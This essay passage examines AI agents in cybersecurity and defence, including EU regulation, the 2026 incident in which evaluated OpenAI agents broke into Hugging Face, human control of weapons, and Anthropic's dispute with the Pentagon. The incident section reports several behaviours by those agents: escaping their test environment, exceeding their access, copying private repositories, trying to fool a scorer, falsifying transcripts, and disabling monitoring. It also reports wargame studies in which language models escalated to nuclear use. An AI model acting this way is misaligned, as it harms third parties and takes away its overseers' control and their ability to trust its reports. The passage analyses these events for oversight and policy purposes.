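Csernatoni and Pawlak argue that European Union rules concentrate on certifying products before sale and do too little about how agents behave afterwards. Testing before sale is still useful for ordinary software, which behaves much the same way each time. An agent's behaviour depends on what it reads and which tools it has, so an agent that passes in one setting may be unsafe in another a month later. The danger may also come from an agent with authorised access, in which case there is no intruder for security software to detect. In February 2026, Microsoft confirmed that a bug had led its Copilot assistant to summarise confidential emails for weeks, despite labels meant to prevent this.

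EU rules emphasise certification before sale, but they also impose duties afterwards. The AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to keep monitoring them after sale, and organisations that use those systems must keep logs and assign people to oversee them. The Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, requires manufacturers to deal with flaws throughout a product's support period. They must also report within 24 hours any flaws that attackers are exploiting, a duty set to begin in September 2026.

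These duties still leave large gaps. The AI Act's high-risk duties are not yet in force and probably won't cover most agents. The Act also excludes systems used only for military or national security purposes, which probably include some of the most capable cyber agents. The Cyber Resilience Act mainly covers product defects, so it helps less when a working agent misuses its legitimate access. It also largely exempts volunteers who write open-source software without a commercial purpose. That seems fair, since a legal duty wouldn't give them more time, but it means the Act does little about the backlog described above.

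Csernatoni and Pawlak want limits on what agents may do, logs of their actions, incident reports and a power to suspend agents whose behaviour changes. They also want controls on access to the services attackers need, such as powerful models, hosting and payments. Limits and logs are useful even when nobody can say who is behind an attack. A power to suspend agents would help only if someone noticed the change in time, and officials may lack the tools to do so. In June, the EU's cybersecurity agency was reportedly still negotiating access to Mythos Preview, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic scales Project Glasswing to 150 partners across 15 countries*.

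### Who can afford automated defence

The main counterargument is that defenders can use agents too. Joyce describes a system in which agents search a company's network, decide which flaws an attacker could reach, write and test patches, and respond to intruders without waiting for a person. Defenders also have some natural advantages. They can read their own code and search it for flaws before release, and one good patch protects everyone who installs it.

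There is decent evidence that AI models help well-staffed organisations find and fix flaws in their own software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, compared with 22 found earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's business customers used a publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, while the open-source projects had patched 97. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to companies fixing their own code, without going through volunteers and formal reports. In a two-week exercise, AISI used several models to search a test copy of its research platform for flaws and repaired one that would have let attackers impersonate other users.

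So a growing backlog is not inevitable, and the third premise is weaker for organisations like these. But faster patching carries risk. Cable told the hearing that 13% of the code changes made by agents in his company's data contained vulnerabilities, though his company sells a remedy. Letting agents install patches without review may therefore add new flaws while repairing old ones, and requiring review brings back the delay of waiting for people.

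An attacker may need only one machine that somebody forgot to update, while the defender has to keep track of every machine. Basic precautions such as requiring a second form of identification at login, limiting what each account can reach and keeping good logs reduce the defender's disadvantage, because they still help when a patch is late.

The models are becoming cheap to use. According to The Decoder, one long attempt at AISI's simulations cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model. Both a town council and a petty criminal could afford any of these. The cheapest model is also less capable, so the prices aren't directly comparable.

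Skilled staff are much harder to afford. Chris Meserole, who directs an industry body for the leading AI developers, told the hearing that small operators in water, healthcare and local government are especially exposed. Attackers used to ignore many of them because breaking in wasn't worth a skilled person's time, but automation removes that protection. These operators often can't take a system offline to update it, or have no one responsible for updates.

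Outside funding has been modest compared with the work. Anthropic offered Glasswing participants up to $100 million in credits for using its model, but initially gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. It added a $35 million fund in August, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Divided evenly among the more than 1,000 open-source projects that the company had scanned by May, the $39 million would come to less than $39,000 each, or a few months of one engineer's pay. The money would pay only for writing patches, and a small water company would still need someone to install them.

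## The 2026 Hugging Face intrusion as a test of oversight

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating left their test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. This was the best-known agent attack of the year, and nobody chose its target, unlike the 2025 espionage campaign, in which people chose the targets. Both companies later published accounts detailed enough to compare when each institution learned something with when it acted.

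### How long each step took

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date (2026) | Event | Days from start of intrusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About May 26 | A team at OpenAI sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | 44 before |
| June 27 | OpenAI's responders trace an alert to the evaluation and let it continue | 12 before |
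| July 9 | The intrusion begins | 0 |
| July 13 | The intrusion ends | 4 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses it | 7 |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to it | 11 |
| July 21 | OpenAI acknowledges this publicly | 12 |
| August 26 | OpenAI and outside reviewers publish reports | 48 |
| September 30 | A Senate subcommittee holds a hearing | 83 |
| November 16 | California sues OpenAI | 130 |

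The count starts on July 9 because that is the date of the earliest actions Hugging Face recovered. OpenAI says the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems began on July 11, and counting from then would shorten each later delay by two days.

Most of the delay inside OpenAI was in interpreting the evidence. Staff had seen agents getting around their limits more than six weeks before the intrusion, and once the company understood what had happened, it stopped the evaluation within about a day. Public institutions took longer, with the Senate hearing 71 days after OpenAI's acknowledgement and California's lawsuit 118 days after it. Both were quick for a government, but the lawsuit took slightly longer than the 3.6 months in which METR estimates that agents' time horizons double.

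### What the agents reached

Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 actions by the intruders, most of which failed. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had communicated with one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

The agents gained administrator-level access to some of Hugging Face's systems and downloaded four private code repositories. According to Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, they opened no customer content except five datasets, apparently related to cybersecurity tests. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered its public models, datasets or software. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data.

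Most of the damage was reversible because Hugging Face could rebuild its machines and replace its passwords and keys, but nobody can undo the copying. The limited damage was partly luck, because the agents were trying to get a better score on a test. An intruder who used the same access to tamper with models that other companies download could have done much more harm.

### What OpenAI knew and did

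OpenAI had more power over the agents than anyone else, and it saw the warning signs first. When a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, responders linked it to the evaluation, but the on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. On July 5, after an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service. The staff took the service offline, blocked the routes they knew about and restarted the cybersecurity evaluations on July 7, two days before the intrusion began.

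OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders handling the July outage did not understand the significance of what another team had seen in May. The company concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

OpenAI had also turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It later ran the review system from its public products over records of the incident and found that the system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. Retrospective tests tend to make a system look more effective than it would have been at the time, but this one suggests that OpenAI already had a useful tool and had not used it on the runs where it was most needed.

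OpenAI's response was broad once it started. By July 23, the company reported that it had shut down all work involving the family of unreleased models behind most of the attack, but it found and stopped one more version on July 29. It also promised better isolation and much more automated monitoring of the reasoning that models write out as they work.

There is already some reason to doubt that this monitoring will be enough. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety group Apollo Research, told the Senate hearing that researchers had seen a model reason in ways people could not fully understand, and that there was no reliable solution yet. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

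### What Hugging Face could do

Hugging Face knew that an automated system was attacking it but did not know whose it was. It could control its own network and what it told the public, but not the agents. Its AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion, and its staff removed the intruders and closed the flaws they had used. The agents had moved through its systems over a weekend, and the company later changed its alerts so that a serious one would reach a responder within minutes on any day. This suggests that its weekend cover had been a weakness.

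The company then used AI to analyse the log, which took hours instead of the usual days. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own computers. Restrictions meant to hinder criminals had therefore slowed the company's investigation. The access levels that Anthropic introduced in October for approved security teams partly address this problem, but they would be of little help during an attack unless the company had already been approved.

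### An outside review on OpenAI's terms

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, to examine the agents' behaviour. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. The first visit began eight days after the company's public acknowledgement. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

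OpenAI limited the review to June 26 through July 13, and the reviewers looked mostly at July 7 through 13. The first message between agents dates from May 12, and OpenAI's decisive alert from July 19. The review period covers about a quarter of that 69-day span, and the week the reviewers concentrated on covers about a tenth. OpenAI also excluded its own investigation and its planned fixes from the review. The reviewers could therefore study why the agents attacked, but not whether staff had good reasons for letting the run continue in June.

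OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. The reviewers stated that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the cases noted in their report. They acknowledged that some of their decisions about wording and redactions were influenced by their need for good relations with AI companies and their wish not to discourage other developers from inviting outside reviewers.

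The reviewers also had too much material to read themselves. Three people had six days to review about 1,300 very long transcripts, or about 72 each per day, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) points out that the reviewers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, and had no access to the unreleased model that ran 95% of the agents. Agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts that the reviewers evaluated, though only on a small scale.

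Even so, the review added to OpenAI's technical report, which describes agents looking online for the answers to their test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool the scorer. This matters for oversight because agents that try to deceive a scorer may also mislead a human supervisor. According to Jackson and Ford, the reviewers' understanding changed greatly when they received fuller data on their last visit. If OpenAI had ended the review after two days, as it originally planned, the reviewers might have published a different account.

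### Police, regulators and Congress

Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement agencies but did not name them. Police can normally demand evidence that a victim can't, but it is unclear which crime they would be investigating. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told senators that criminal statutes traditionally depend on proving human intent. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) found no clear-cut answer under existing federal law.

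California's SB 53, a law written for the most advanced AI models, did not apply to the intrusion. It requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). A loss of control counts only if it results in death or injury, and the other categories are also narrow, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. An official from the office told a state hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports.

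A lower reporting threshold alone would have changed little in July. A report due 15 days after OpenAI's discovery could have arrived as late as August 4, two weeks after the company told the public, and the law exempts such reports from public records requests. A duty to report near misses might have been much more useful, since a report on the late May sighting would have been due about June 10, four weeks before the intrusion. The agency would still have had to understand the report, and OpenAI's own responders failed to understand similar evidence.

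State attorneys general instead used laws that are not specific to AI. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI under consumer-protection law in late August (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*, 2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served a subpoena on September 30 and sued on November 16, alleging that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and created a public nuisance. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports his claim that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27.

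Bonta wants court orders that would make OpenAI change its practices and give up any related profits, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. A court might count violations differently, but the orders would probably still matter more than the penalties. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that a public interest law group had already sued on September 29. The group wants a court to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI calls that suit meritless.

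Congress can compel testimony and documents, but at first it relied on what the companies chose to publish. Senator Maria Cantwell raised the incident at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing about a week after OpenAI's acknowledgement. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation. He called OpenAI's handling of the test "reckless" and objected to redactions in its report, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The News International's *OpenAI faces senate probe after Rogue AI agents breach Hugging Face* (2026) reports that he asked 16 questions and set an October 1 deadline.

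Hawley also chaired the hearing on September 30. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Yuqing Liu, 2026) reports that he invited OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who declined to appear. Chris Painter, METR's president, drew on the outside review to describe the attack, so the senators learned about it largely from people whose access OpenAI had controlled. Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that companies may never report many such incidents. Senators Gary Peters and Joni Ernst feared that slowing down would help China, while Ruben Gallego doubted that China's government, which restricts its internet so tightly, would let agents operate unchecked.

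### Four readings of the incident

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", and *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, by one of the outside investigators, calls it a major one. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, describes it as the first publicly verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved third party's systems from start to finish on their own. On this reading, the incident is new evidence that capable agents can escape supervision. This reading accounts for the cooperation among hundreds of agents, some of which went ahead with the attack after reasoning that it was probably outside their task.

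But this reading doesn't explain why people who saw warnings in May, June and early July let the agents continue. The missing safeguards also mattered. In later tests, OpenAI found that the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT. The incident is therefore weak evidence about what ordinary customers' agents will do, but much better evidence about what happens inside AI companies, where the newest models may run with fewer safeguards and outsiders see least.

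Recorded Future, which sells security intelligence, sees the intrusion as a more ordinary failure of security management. Its analysts found the techniques largely familiar, though they grant that agents had not previously chosen and combined the steps themselves. They argue that a company that removes safeguards from a model should compensate with strict isolation, live monitoring and automatic shutdown. Their account explains the missed warnings well. Basic precautions still stop some attacks. Kurt Gaudette, of the security company Dragos, told the Senate hearing that an AI-assisted attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, failed because the utility had changed its default passwords.

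Recorded Future's explanation leaves out how hard the agents were to contain. They found flaws that the software's makers didn't know about. Mismanagement at one company also can't explain the wider pattern. METR had documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies in which agents defied their developers' or users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. If every leading developer is prone to the same ordinary failure, better management at OpenAI would solve only a small part of the problem.

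Voluntary disclosure seems to have worked best for this incident, which the victim had already made public. Hugging Face told the public within three days of the intrusion's end, and OpenAI acknowledged its role a day after finding the connection. OpenAI then published a long report and let outsiders examine raw records, though Platformer notes that no rule required that much detail. Wijk and colleagues call the review an excellent precedent. These disclosures are why so much is known about the intrusion, but if Bonta's figures are right, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 incidents.

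That supports the fourth reading, that oversight depended on the victim. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and shut down the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI made the connection. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises the state's complaint as saying that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. This somewhat overstates the case, because by OpenAI's account, its own alert on July 19 started the investigation that turned up Hugging Face's credentials, and Hugging Face then confirmed the link. OpenAI might well have found the connection without Hugging Face's announcement, but only after the intrusion was over.

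The last reading fits the timeline best and is the most worrying for other potential victims. Hugging Face is an AI company with automated detection and staff who could analyse thousands of hostile actions within hours. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI has since warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems. He also reports that, according to the state, some of those agents reached employees' names, birth dates and addresses. It's unclear how many of those organisations had noticed before OpenAI told them.

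## Agents in defence and the time left for human decisions

In some military uses of AI, people have less than a minute to decide, whereas OpenAI's staff had more than six weeks to make sense of the warnings before agents broke into Hugging Face. Defence is a hard test of the third premise, about harm that is hard to undo, because a mistake can kill people or widen a war before anyone reviews it.

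### Weapons, target lists and cyber operations

An *autonomous weapon* selects and attacks targets without human intervention. *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, by the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, uses roughly this definition and warns that such weapons are already in use. Some need very little AI. The Israeli Harpy, a drone from the 1990s, circles until it detects an enemy radar and then dives into it. In Ukraine, pilots usually choose a target by video, but some drones steer themselves over the last few hundred metres because jamming often cuts the radio link. These drones fall outside a strict definition because a person chose the target. However, nobody can call off the attack once the link is gone.

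Other military AI recommends targets, and people do the firing. It may compare satellite images, phone records and intercepted messages, then list people or buildings to attack. The US military confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in its 2026 conflict with Iran and said humans made the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

Agents can also plan or run cyber operations. An intrusion may take thousands of small steps, so a person can approve the goal and the limits but could not realistically approve every action. The UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons mostly leave out cyber agents.

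### What it means to have a person in control

A person is *in the loop* if the system cannot use force until she approves, *on the loop* if the system acts by itself but she can stop it, and *out of the loop* if nobody can intervene once the system is running. The difference between the first two matters most when the person is distracted or unsure, because doing nothing prevents an attack if she is in the loop but allows it if she is on the loop.

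These labels describe the controls but indicate little about the quality of the decision. In 2024 the magazine *+972* interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers about a system called Lavender, which they said had marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike. If true, the person in the loop contributed very little to the decision. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said analysts had to check each target independently.

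Those targets did not require such speed. A hundred analysts working 40 hours a week could have spent half an hour on each of the 37,000 names in less than five weeks. An army that sets its own pace can slow down, which is much harder when a missile is on its way.

*Meaningful human control* is a contested standard for how much a person must understand and decide when a weapon uses force. Most versions require the person to know what the weapon is likely to hit and to have enough time and information to judge whether the attack is lawful. Strict versions require that judgment for each attack. Looser ones accept a judgment a commander made hours earlier when deciding where, for how long and against what kind of target the weapon could operate. A ship's automatic gun could meet a looser version of the standard but not a strict one.

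### Twenty-nine seconds

Suppose a ship's radar picks up a missile 20 kilometres away, flying at 700 metres a second, or about twice the speed of sound. A missile that skims the waves can get this close unseen because the curve of the Earth hides it. It will arrive in

20,000 m ÷ 700 m/s ≈ 29 seconds

The crew can't spend all of that time deciding. Suppose the radar needs five seconds to confirm a detection, and the ship's interceptor flies as fast as the missile and must hit it at least five kilometres from the ship. The missile reaches that distance after 21 seconds and the interceptor needs seven, so the crew must launch within about 14 seconds of first detecting the missile. After the radar's five seconds, a person has about nine seconds to decide. If eight missiles arrive together, that is little more than one second for each.

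Nine seconds is enough time for a trained officer to see that something is fast, low and approaching, and press a button, but not to radio a possible airliner and wait for an answer, or ask another ship what its radar shows. She would mostly be confirming the computer's assessment.

Navies accepted automatic defensive fire decades ago. In 1967, Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with Soviet-made missiles, and other navies began to look for faster defences. In 1980, the US Navy introduced the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can find, track and shoot at incoming missiles by itself. The crew decides when to switch it to automatic and can stop it, so they are at least formally on the loop. Leaving it off is also risky. In 1987, two Iraqi missiles hit the frigate USS *Stark* and killed 37 sailors while its Phalanx was on standby.

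The guns have also made mistakes. In 1991, one ship's Phalanx fired at decoys launched by the battleship *Missouri* and hit the battleship. Navies could tolerate such errors because the gun has a short range and few civilian objects behave like an incoming missile. A drone that searches for people in a town has a longer range, and many civilians there may behave like its targets.

More time does not guarantee a better decision. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner about seven minutes after it took off, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computer correctly recorded the plane climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them.

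### Petrov's hesitation

On September 26, 1983, Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre when its computers reported one American missile launch and then four more. He told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. He also distrusted the new system, and the ground radars showed nothing. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the satellite alarm.

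A missile launched from the United States would have taken about half an hour to arrive, roughly 60 times as long as the one in the ship example. Petrov used part of that time to compare the alarm with things the computers did not take into account, such as how a country would probably start a nuclear war. An automatic rule based on the computers' reliability rating would have passed the warning on, because the rating was high.

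The evidence doesn't show that Petrov prevented a nuclear war, as is often claimed. He had no power to launch anything, his superiors might also have doubted the alarm, and he later said he had been only about half sure it was false. But his case and that of the *Vincennes* suggest that time to decide is useful mainly when people have independent information and feel free to disbelieve the machine. An operator who approves hundreds of correct recommendations in a row is likely to stop questioning them.

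### How two automated forces might escalate

Automated forces could also leave governments too little time to negotiate. Suppose one country's patrol drone mistakes a radar test for attack preparations and jams the radar. The other country's air defences treat the jamming as the start of an attack and shoot the drone down. The first country's system then strikes the launcher. If each response takes two seconds, the two forces can make 30 moves in a minute, before any officer has worked out what the first move was. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev had 13 days to negotiate, and some of their messages took about half a day to get through.

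Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, calls this a "flash war" in his book *Army of None* (2018), by analogy with the flash crash of 2010. Stock exchanges have circuit breakers, rules that automatically halt trading for everyone after a sharp fall, but nobody has the authority to impose a halt on two rival armies.

Automatic ship defences have operated for more than 40 years without starting a war, which is good evidence against the broadest claim that automatic weapons lead to escalation. But a Phalanx gun only shoots at what is already coming towards the ship. Escalation at machine speed would require systems that attack launchers, bases or networks without human approval, and two governments willing to leave them switched on during a crisis. Governments have strong reasons to refuse, and their main reason to agree is fear that the other side will act faster, which grows as response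 times shrink. Good defences can also calm a crisis, because a commander who expects to survive the first shot can wait for more information.

Nobody has fought a war between forces that rely heavily on autonomous systems, so the evidence comes from games. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong and colleagues, RAND, 2020) describes one in which people played out a crisis in East Asia between such forces. The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. This is the most direct test of how that speed affects escalation, but it was a single game, and people had to imagine how the machines would behave.

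In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues let language models make the decisions for eight fictional countries, each run by a copy of the same model. Each game lasted 14 turns, and every turn the models chose from 27 actions ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models tested tended to escalate in ways that were hard to predict, and some games ended in nuclear strikes. The most violent model was a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training, which a sensible government would not deploy.

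In early 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran 21 games in which newer models led opposing nuclear-armed states. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, though all-out nuclear war was rare. GPT-5.2 was mostly restrained in open-ended games but became much more aggressive when it knew the game would end at a fixed turn. This suggests that time pressure can change a model's choices as well as a person's.

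These studies had no human players for comparison, so they can't show that people would have done better. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models agreed with the experts on the broad course of action but differed on many particular decisions. Telling the models that the players were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to the models' choices, which suggests they may be unreliable for predicting what an opponent will do.

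All the models in these studies are now out of date. The games were also turn-based, with a menu of actions that the researchers had written, so none measured what happens when machines respond within seconds. The studies give good reason to keep language models from managing a crisis, but they are weak evidence about the effect of speed.

### Humanitarian law and Directive 3000.09

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, applies to every weapon. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians and take feasible precautions to spare civilians. They must not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Countries that have joined the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions must also check whether each new weapon would be lawful. None of these rules specifies how much time a person must have to decide on an attack,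 or how much they must know about each target.

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It permits these weapons but requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before use. The directive exempts several kinds, including supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden attacks, so a Phalanx would not need the review. The deputy secretary can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

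The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out that the key phrase has lacked a clear definition. "Appropriate" judgment might mean approving each shot or only the mission. Tan's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) argues for updating the Pentagon's definitions instead of replacing them. A directive is also an internal policy, which the secretary who issues it can change.

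In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a bill that would write the review process into law and make the standard more precise. Operators would need a way to supervise a weapon, interrupt it and take manual control. The military would have to record how each system selected its targets and keep a database of failures and near misses. The bill would also bar AI from making any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

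The same draft urges the military to "maximize uses" of these technologies. It would make the Pentagon's testing office responsible for checking that weapons work against an adapting enemy, but the Pentagon was then asking Congress to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. The requirement would do little if the office lacked the staff to test the weapons. Also in June, President Donald Trump told the armed forces to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*).

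### Twelve years of talks in Geneva

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular kinds of weapon. An expert group has led the work since 2017. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. The ICRC called the outcome of the last review conference, in 2021, a missed opportunity.

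Support is much broader where countries vote. In 2023, 164 countries backed a General Assembly resolution on the need to address these weapons, according to the ICRC. The ICRC and the UN secretary-general had together called for a treaty by 2026. On October 29, 2026, 163 countries voted for another resolution (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador, had just proposed that the CCW negotiate a draft protocol by 2028, with 15 days of talks a year.

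The proposal failed at the review conference in November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the two countries weakened the text. They had done the same in September, when the expert group adopted what Løvold calls a heavily watered-down report. Russia blocked the agenda on the conference's first day. A clear majority still supported negotiating a binding protocol, but by the last night it had settled for a vague "instrument". At about two in the morning on November 21, the text still proposed to "negotiate" this instrument and mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both, and by 3:30 the parties had agreed only to "elaborate" it. Løvold openly favours a treaty, but the final wording supports his account.

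The expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to write the instrument, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Countries will decide only afterwards whether it will be binding. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty. Even if the group finishes on time, the talks will have taken 14 years.

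The campaign group Stop Killer Robots announced during the conference that 98 countries supported a binding instrument. JURIST describes the 98 as countries that support one or are open to negotiating one, which is a weaker commitment. On either description, the delay comes more from disagreement among a few powerful countries than from general slowness. The same convention banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army had used them. That ban was probably easier to agree on because few armies badly wanted the lasers.

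### Is existing law enough?

At the conference, Russia argued that humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms. Part of their case is sound. A commander who releases a weapon that can't distinguish soldiers from civilians in a crowded town breaks the law whether or not it uses AI. Commanders are also responsible for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to act. A country can be liable for what its forces do, even if no individual is guilty. Supporters of this view add that a treaty might ban future weapons that would harm fewer civilians than frightened soldiers do.

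Command responsibility is harder to apply to software, because it usually depends on a subordinate's crime and a program can't commit one. If an autonomous drone passes its legal review, a commander uses it as instructed, and it kills a family because of an error nobody foresaw, a prosecutor might find nobody who had the knowledge or intent that a war crime requires. The same can happen with a faulty missile, but it will probably happen more often as militaries leave more decisions to software.

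The ICRC argues that users of autonomous weapons often won't know who or what the weapon will strike, which makes their existing duties hard to carry out. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) describes two bans that the UN and the ICRC want. One covers weapons whose effects the operator cannot predict, and the other covers autonomous weapons that target people. The second ban would be easier to apply, because it doesn't require agreement on how predictable a weapon's effects must be, and it would not affect missile defences.

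Any treaty would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles and measure uranium, but the difference between a drone that needs human approval to attack and one that doesn't may be a software setting that an army can change in minutes. The Senate committee's proposal to keep records of target selection would help later investigations if governments shared the records. A treaty would also do little to restrain countries that didn't join. Russia and the United States never joined the 1997 landmine treaty, which other countries negotiated outside the CCW.

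Existing law is therefore adequate to condemn a plainly reckless attack, but it doesn't settle how much human judgment is enough, so each military currently decides for itself. A treaty could settle the question for its members even without inspections, because armed forces write their training and purchasing rules around clear prohibitions.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic tried to set such limits by contract. American defence and intelligence agencies had used its model, Claude, since 2024. The company's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic could not enforce these limits technically or directly see how the military used the model. The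 Pentagon did not at first treat the limits as a security risk. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI made possible. On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would treat it as a danger to national security by labelling it a supply chain risk and shutting it out of defence work. Alternatively, he might treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

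Anthropic refused. On February 27, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no defence contractor could do any business with it. Trump gave agencies six months to phase the products out, which suggests that some already depended on them.

The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, had said that the department did not want weapons that operate without human involvement, or mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal. If that was true, the two restrictions would have had little practical effect, and the dispute was mostly about who decides how the Pentagon could use Claude. American law does not ban autonomous weapons, and Hegseth could change Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on them. If the policy changed to allow it, a promise to obey the law would have left the Pentagon free to use Claude in such weapons, while Anthropic's contract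 would still have prohibited that use.

The best argument for the Pentagon is that elected governments should make military decisions. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a vendor's control over lawful military uses makes operations uncertain. A commander would reasonably worry that a supplier's lawyers might object during a war. But the Pentagon could have addressed that concern by buying from another company, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch.

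Two courts have since disagreed with each other, partly because the Pentagon used two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions on March 26, less than a month after they began. On August 27 she ruled that the actions were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism and that the label violated the procurement law it was based on. She found no reason to believe that the company would sabotage its own model.

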